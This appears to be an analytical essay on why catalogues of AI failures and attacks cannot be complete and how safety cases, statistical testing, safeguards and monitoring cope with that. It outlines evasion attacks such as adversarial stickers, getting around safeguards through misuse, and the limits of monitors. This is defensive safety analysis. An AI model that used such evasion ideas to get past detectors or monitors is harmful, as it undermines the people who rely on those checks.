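Suppose an attacker wants a pedestrian detector to miss people. The attacker knows exactly how the detector works and can place objects in the street, but cannot change the training data, the code or the model, and cannot send the detector trial images. In the scheme that Vassilev and colleagues use, every kind of poisoning requires control of the training data, the code or the model, so this attacker cannot use any of them. Attacks on privacy don't fit the attacker's goal. Of the 15 entries for predictive AI, only "evasion" remains, which means altering what the model sees so that it gives a wrong answer.

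A list whose only entry is "evasion" is complete relative to the threat model, but it is nearly useless as a set of tests because "evasion" covers every object that anyone could put in a street. In the 2018 review, Athalye and colleagues kept to the threat model that each defence's makers had chosen and still broke six of the nine defences completely. A threat model can therefore make a list of categories complete without making the list of techniques complete.

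Attackers can also ignore the threat model. One might bribe an employee of the company that labels the images, and the list would have no entry for that. Stating the threat model at least shows that the developers trusted the labelling company, so readers can question that assumption. The assumption about the attacker's knowledge is the easiest to make safe. If developers assume the attacker knows everything about the system, a leak does not invalidate the list.

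### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change within a stated bound can alter a model's answer for a given input. It covers every technique that stays within the bound, including those nobody has invented yet, so there is no need to list them.

The idea is easiest to see in a very simple detector that calculates a score

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

from the brightness values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of an image and reports a pedestrian if the score is positive. If an attacker can change each value by at most *ε*, the score can fall by at most *ε*(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|). Suppose the score is 3 and the absolute weights add up to 20. With *ε* = 0.1, the score can fall by at most 2, so the detector will still report the pedestrian whatever the attacker does within that bound. With *ε* = 0.2, it could fall by 4, and there is no guarantee.

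An exact calculation usually takes too much computation for deep networks, as Katz and colleagues showed in their work on aircraft networks, so researchers often use looser bounds. With looser bounds, an image may fail to get a certificate even though no successful attack on it exists.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied the idea to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their program classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. For 49 percent of the test images, the answer was right and they could certify, with high statistical confidence, that it would stay right for any change of size less than 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values, each of which is on a scale from 0 to 1.

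That bound of 0.5 is small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about a third of a brightness level, on the usual scale of 256 levels. A sticker covering 1 percent of the image and changing each value there by half the scale would have a size of about 19, nearly 40 times the bound. The certificate therefore gives no protection against the sticker, even though a person might hardly notice it.

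A certificate also covers only the answer to a particular input. It doesn't stop someone from copying the model or recovering its training data, and it doesn't show that the answer is right, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to every image is perfectly robust. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of general security proofs that cryptography often relies on, and that other researchers have begun to prove limits on how well common mitigations can work. Within its bound, though, a certificate is the only reply that refutes the argument's fifth premise, because no change to that input within the bound can alter the model's answer.

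### Whether goals change more slowly than techniques

Attackers may keep inventing techniques while their goals stay much the same. If so, a list of goals could be nearly complete even though a list of techniques never will be. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The two catalogues offer a way to check this idea because both divide attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

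| Catalogue | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| ATLAS | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| ATLAS | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 |
| ATLAS | August 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |
| ATT&CK | October 2021 | 14 | 188 | 379 |
| ATT&CK | October 2024 | 14 | 203 | 453 |
| ATT&CK | April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| ATT&CK | October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

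The first two rows come from MITRE (2021) and its September 2025 update. The next two come from security companies' pages, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*. The ATT&CK rows cover its main catalogue for company systems and come from four editions of MITRE's *Updates* (2021, 2024, April 2026 and October 2026).

The pattern fits the claim. In about five years, the number of techniques in ATLAS more than tripled, while the number of tactics was the same at the end as at the start. ATT&CK gained 39 techniques and one tactic, but MITRE added the tactic by splitting "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", not by identifying a new goal.

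Some of this stability comes from how people draw up the lists. Tactics are broad categories, which change slowly whatever happens in the world, as the subdomains of the AI Risk Repository did. Editors also decide what counts as a tactic. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) used a version of ATLAS with 14 tactics, two fewer than at launch. Editorial decisions probably explain the difference, since attackers are unlikely to have given up two of their goals and later resumed them.

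ATT&CK also suggests that the growth of a list of techniques can slow without stopping. ATT&CK first appeared in 2013, and its number of techniques grew by about a fifth in the five years to October 2026. That was much slower than ATLAS's growth, but the latest release of ATT&CK still added some techniques. A list that stops growing altogether may only have lost its contributors. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 public vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, 13 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years, although AI systems surely continued to develop new vulnerabilities after 2023.

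Attackers' goals can change too. Vassilev and colleagues give attackers of predictive AI three goals: making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results and extracting private information. For generative AI they add a fourth, misuse, which means getting a model to do something harmful that its developers tried to prevent. They explain that developers' safeguards against misuse gave attackers something new to attack. A list of attacks on a model without safeguards would have no entry for getting around them.

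## How safety is argued when the catalogue is admitted to be incomplete

Someone has to decide whether a system may go into use even when the list of its possible failures can't be completed. Engineers usually set out the reasons for that decision in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides one large claim into smaller ones until a test or a document can support each. An incomplete list of failures can be part of a safety case if another part of the argument deals with the gaps.

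### A driverless regional train

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, work through part of a safety case for a driverless regional train. They look at one component, a track detector that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. They start from a catalogue that extends the nine safety concerns Willers and colleagues published in 2020. They drop the concerns that don't apply, split each of the others into goals, and give every goal at least one "verifiable requirement", which is either met or not met.

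One of the concerns is "lack of robustness". Nobody can measure that directly, so Schnitzer and colleagues divide it into three goals:

| Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks are not relevant to this train | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve a written argument |
| The detector copes with the bad conditions in its operational design domain | It reaches a minimum score in every listed condition |
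| A search has shown no unknown weaknesses | It reaches a minimum score on images from the search |

For the second goal, they list six kinds of condition: sensor noise, bad lighting, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. The requirement is

*PI*(*D*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ for every condition *i*

where *D*ᵢ is a set of images showing the condition, *PI* is a measure of performance and *v*ᵢ is the lowest acceptable score. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest a measure based on "intersection over union". This is the number of pixels that both the detector and the correct answer mark as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If each marks 1,000 pixels and they agree on 800, the score is 800 / 1,200, or 0.67.

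Real images of every condition are scarce, so the team alters ordinary ones, for example by changing the brightness. A good score therefore supports the goal only if the altered images resemble real ones, which Schnitzer and colleagues treat as a separate concern with its own requirements. They leave the thresholds to a team of experts, who must consider how likely and how severe each condition is.

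They concede that it is difficult to claim that the six conditions are complete. The conditions come from a description of the operational design domain, which they assume is adequate, so the tests will also miss anything the description leaves out. They therefore add the third goal, which calls for a "counterfactual analysis", their name for a search for new conditions in which the detector does badly.

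The requirement for this goal is weaker than the goal itself. The images come only from conditions that the search found, so the detector can pass while other weaknesses remain. Schnitzer and colleagues do not specify how to search or how thorough the search must be. In tests by Plumb and colleagues, even the best method for photographs missed more than half of the planted blind spots. The requirement also sets one threshold for all the new conditions together. If the search produced equal numbers of images for 20 conditions, a detector that scored 0.9 in 19 of them and zero in the last would average 0.855 and pass a threshold of 0.8. Giving each new condition its own threshold, as the listed conditions have, would fix this problem but would not reveal weaknesses that the search missed.

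Schnitzer and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks because the train's risk analysis found a negligible chance that anybody would design an image to hijack the system, and because researchers dispute the benefit of testing against such attacks. Doubts about testing don't show that attacks are irrelevant, since the train may need a different protection if the tests don't help. The chance of an attack could also stop being negligible, because a large fleet carrying commuters is a more attractive target than one experimental train. The written argument should therefore include a date for expert review.

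Schnitzer and colleagues point out that meeting every requirement would still not give the probability that the train causes harm. They present their method as one part of a larger safety case.

### Accepting risk from unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, lets developers release a car without listing every hazardous scenario, provided they validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Abrecht and colleagues explain that clause 11 sets this requirement. Clause 13 then requires developers to monitor the car in the field, both to check their estimate of that risk and to identify new risks as the world changes.

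Someone has to decide what "acceptable" means. In *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023) describe several criteria from other industries, such as being "generally at least as good as" what already exists. For automated driving, they report growing attention to "positive risk balance", meaning that the system is statistically safer than human drivers. But a car that kills fewer people overall could still kill more cyclists, and Koopman and Wagner want the target to account for whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

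Clause 11 does not prove that the scenes used for validation resemble those the car will meet. Abrecht and colleagues say there will always be a gap between the sampled data and the operational design domain. The monitoring under clause 13 should reveal the consequences of that gap, but only if it detects failures.

### The rule of three

Statistical testing can avoid the list altogether, because a crash counts against the car whatever caused it. Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash and that the car drives *n* miles without one. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

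*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 percent. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what was known before the test.

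Zhao and colleagues compare their own method with a well-known study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND took the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is no worse, its makers would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Zhao and colleagues put the public-road testing of Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, at more than 20 million miles in 2020. Even if nobody had died in 20 million miles, the upper bound would have been about 14 times the human rate.

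The calculation assumes that neither the car nor its driving conditions change. In practice, developers update the software during the tests and then send the cars to new places. Koopman and Wagner warn that they may also collect mostly "easy" miles. Suppose a car passes the test before electric scooters arrive, and riders then appear on 1 percent of its miles. If the death rate on those miles is a thousand times as high as on the others, the overall rate rises about elevenfold. The result from the 275 million test miles is still correct, but only for roads without scooters.

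### Starting with some confidence

Zhao and colleagues try to reduce the road-test mileage by taking into account what engineers already know. Many cars have a relatively simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, and engineers can often verify it by conventional methods. If they have good reason to trust it before road testing begins, fewer miles should be enough.

Bayes' theorem can combine such prior confidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one. When a test produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of distribution can strongly affect the answer.

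Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineers state only their confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target *ε*, along with a lower limit on the rate that any car could achieve. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits those statements and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. With no failures in *n* miles, the confidence that the rate is below the required bound *p* is at least

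*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / (*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

In this worst case, a good car just meets its target and a bad car is only slightly worse than the bound. Such a bad car is the hardest to detect because it will often complete the test without a death.

Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that their car is at least a hundred times safer than the human benchmark. They then need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that it is no worse than the benchmark, instead of RAND's 275 million. The saving depends heavily on the 90 percent:

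| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death needed to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The method is conservative about the parts of the prior that engineers don't specify, but it takes *θ* as given. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on evidence such as simulations, verification and how often similar systems with similar evidence later proved safe. If the engineers instead rely on tests of listed conditions, a gap in the list can make them overconfident. A team that should have been 80 percent confident but set *θ* at 90 percent would stop after less than half the miles it needed.

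Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to cases where the failure rate changes, such as with a new software version or in another country. Engineers then have to say how the old and new rates relate. This is better than assuming the rates are the same, but the engineers could still have missed whatever makes the new country dangerous.

### Safeguards that act whatever the cause

Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* why a safety argument usually can't rest on the network alone. For the most critical class of safety function, engineering standards set a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Common classification models make a mistake in between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases. By the rule of three, demonstrating the easier target takes 30,000 demands without a failure. A model that errs once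 in 1,000 demands would have about one chance in ten trillion of passing that test.

Some safeguards work regardless of why the network failed. A robot whose motor is too weak to injure anyone is harmless whether it has failed to see a worker, misread a command or lost its data connection. A light barrier that stops a machine when something crosses the beam works the same way for a person, a ladder or an object that no engineer thought of. Engineers still need a list of ways the safeguard could fail, but it should be much shorter than one for the network.

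Such safeguards can reduce performance. A weak robot lifts less, and a vehicle that stops for every plastic bag is slow. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a train halts in a tunnel filling with smoke. Developers therefore often prefer safeguards that respond to the situation, such as slowing the robot only when a person is near or steering the vehicle around an obstacle.

The more a safeguard depends on perception, the more it needs its own catalogue of triggering conditions, which brings back some of the original problem of completeness. Adler and Klaes describe an infrared camera that finds workers by their body heat, which works only if their clothes let enough heat through. They also point out that a mobile robot may take the wrong evasive action around a type of moving object that its engineers didn't know about.

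A safety case also has to show that the safeguard doesn't fail together with the thing it guards. If a detector and a second sensor each miss one person in 1,000 independently, both will miss the same person about once in a million. If they share a weakness that accounts for 1 percent of the detector's misses, such as a kind of fog that blinds both, the rate rises to about 11 in a million. The engineers may not have thought of that fog, and testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal that they share the weakness.

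### Learning from use

Koopman and Wagner begin with a circular problem. Only large-scale use can show whether a self-driving car is acceptably safe, but its makers need to justify that use beforehand. Their answer is "Positive Trust Balance", which has four parts:

- Developers validate the car as far as is reasonably practicable, by analysis, simulation and testing.
- They follow established engineering practice and avoid known mistakes, such as training a network on the data meant for testing it.
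- They collect feedback from operation and act on it before accidents accumulate.
- They maintain a safety culture, so that nobody uses the promise of later updates to justify a poor first release.

Under this approach, developers need evidence that the expected level of safety is acceptable at release, but they may still be quite uncertain about the true level. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that their car causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and a 10 percent chance that it causes five times as many. The expected rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 times the human rate, so the car is slightly safer on average even though it could turn out to be much more dangerous than human drivers.

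Near misses can show developers whether a self-driving car is safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and the car causes either half as many or five times as many. A pilot of one million miles will very probably have no deaths in either case. But if there are 1,000 near misses for every death, the developers should see about five near misses with the safer car and about 50 with the more dangerous one. If they see about 50, they could stop the pilot, probably before anyone died.

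Koopman and Wagner recommend getting this feedback from the safety performance indicators in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. An indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case. If the case claims that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in a million, an indicator could count the pedestrians that a second sensor finds but the detector misses. A high count would undermine the claim even if no pedestrian was hurt. Another indicator could count events that fit no entry in the failure catalogue, so that a team could track the gaps in the list.

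This argument assumes without proof that dangerous failures give detectable warnings before they cause losses. Near misses might outnumber losses by 1,000 to one for late braking but not for scooter riders whom every sensor misses, because a computer that doesn't detect a rider won't record a near miss either. Koopman and Wagner claim only that feedback helps "in general" when near misses are much more common than losses. Heavy tails weaken the argument further, because fixing the cause of one near miss may do little to prevent the next.

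The public also bears part of the risk while developers are learning. Koopman and Wagner rule out releasing a car that its makers suspect is unacceptable, and they expect a response to every incident, including near misses. Outsiders have to trust that the company will respond even when that means withdrawing a profitable fleet, so the safety case should include evidence of how the company has handled earlier incidents.

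### Writing the doubts down

A safety case can also record unresolved doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, calls these doubts "defeaters" and keeps them in the argument along with the responses to them. A defeater may challenge a claim, the evidence for it or the reasoning that connects them, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). One example of a defeater in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is that "the case is incomplete" because the engineers have not addressed certain hazards.

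The train's safety case could contain the defeater "a condition missing from the six makes the detector fail". The engineers could answer part of it with the results of their search. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that whatever they couldn't answer would become a residual doubt, which somebody would have to accept before the case was finished. A good entry would say who accepted the doubt and why, perhaps because the train runs slowly wherever people can reach the track. The doubt would remain, but a regulator could see it and disagree with the decision to accept it.

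One way to measure progress is to write the number of resolved defeaters next to the total. A case with eight of ten resolved scores 8|10. If a critic then thinks of two more, the score falls to 8|12, while a team that raised only two defeaters and resolved both scores a perfect 2|2. The score has the same weakness as catalogue coverage because it depends on a list that the case's authors wrote.

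Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to express confidence as a probability. They took a small part of a safety case claiming that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95 percent confidence in each, their confidence in the conclusion would have been only about 70 percent.

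Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. They add that their example treats the components as independent, and that several different arguments for the same claim could improve the result.

Such a calculation leaves out doubts that nobody has raised. If the argument also depends on an unnoticed eighth component that is only 90 percent likely to hold, the real figure is about 86 percent, but the reported figure will still be 95. Barrett and colleagues consider blind spots inevitable when developers assess their own systems, so they recommend outside critics whose explicit aim is to find flaws.

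### What the rules demand

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both expect developers to keep looking for problems after release. UL 4600 is organised around a safety case, but Cieslik and colleagues describe it as a catalogue of good practices too. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also covers the evidence for a safety argument about the AI. Abrecht and colleagues report that the concept of safety concerns helped inspire it, so agreement between a team's list of safety concerns and ISO/PAS 8800 is weak evidence that the list is complete.

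The European Union's AI Act bases its requirements for high-risk systems on what a competent provider could foresee, rather than on a logically complete list of risks. Once these requirements apply, providers will have to identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of a system in its intended use. They will also have to evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and any other risks that emerge from monitoring after the sale, and they must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

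Cieslik and colleagues identify the lack of an exact interpretation of "reasonably foreseeable" as a problem for safety arguments about automated driving. Public catalogues should make the standard stricter, because a provider can hardly call a failure unforeseeable if the AI Risk Repository has listed it for two years. This argument is weaker for triggering conditions, because a catalogue may warn of new types of road user without listing the specific type that a vehicle later encounters.

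The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats its list of risks as a minimum. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks their models could create and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. This is a sensible way to use an incomplete list, although a company can meet the duty to look for other risks with much less effort than it spends on the four named ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk, and the company expects to update it as its processes and legal duties change.

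OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

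OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This pause doesn't require anyone to diagnose the problem, but a monitor must still detect that something is wrong to trigger the alert. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

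OpenAI's experience supports this approach. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. The company concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." But everyone with a veto under the September guidelines works for the company that wants the training run to succeed, which makes them a weaker check than the outside critics Barrett and colleagues recommend.

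### Whether completeness returns as an assumption

A sceptic can object that developers who no longer claim their list contains every failure now claim that their test miles include every condition that matters, or that their monitor will detect every surprise. These claims may be just as hard to prove as the completeness that Birkemeyer and colleagues called infeasible.

The objection is right that each argument needs such an assumption. But developers can check some of these assumptions in ways that they cannot check a list:

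| Argument | What it assumes | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free miles | Future conditions resemble those in the test | Compare the two records every month |
| Prior confidence | Engineers judged the earlier evidence correctly | See how often similar judgements were right |
| Independent safeguard | It doesn't fail together with the network | Compare the times at which each one fails |
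| Monitoring | The monitor notices failures | Stage failures and count how many it catches |
| Recorded doubts | Critics raised the doubts that matter | Bring in new critics and count what they add |

For example, the train runs on known lines, so its operator can log the weather, the light and the state of the camera on every journey. The operator could claim in the safety case that the detector is safe enough as long as no more than 1 percent of images fall outside the tested ranges, and the safety case could lapse automatically above that level. The operator could also place 300 test objects on a closed track. If the monitor flagged all of them, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1 percent.

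This reply is good because the assumption, unlike the claim that the list is complete, has limits and a consequence if it fails. That claim isn't limited to a number of trains or a period of time, and only a failure missing from the list can refute it. An assumption about one line, at one speed, for one year is much easier to examine.

However, the staged failures include only kinds that someone thought of. A miss rate below 1 percent for planted boxes and dummies is weak evidence that an unforeseen object won't fool both the detector and the monitor. The log is also limited to the attributes that the operator chose to measure. Some failures will therefore be discovered only when they cause harm.

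Relying on reports to find unlisted failures works better when the harm is easy to see. People notice a train crash whatever caused it, and investigators can work backwards to a failure that no list contained. But nobody may notice that a chatbot has given thousands of people slightly bad financial advice. For such a system, a low count of reported failures is weak evidence of safety, and its developers need to examine random samples of its output instead of waiting for complaints.

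Even after a failure is detected, it takes time to fix. Suppose a new hazard causes one near miss per 100,000 miles and engineers need ten days to fix it. A fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day will have about one more near miss in that time, while a fleet a hundred times as large will have about 100. A developer who relies on monitoring to catch failures missing from a list therefore has a strong reason to expand slowly.
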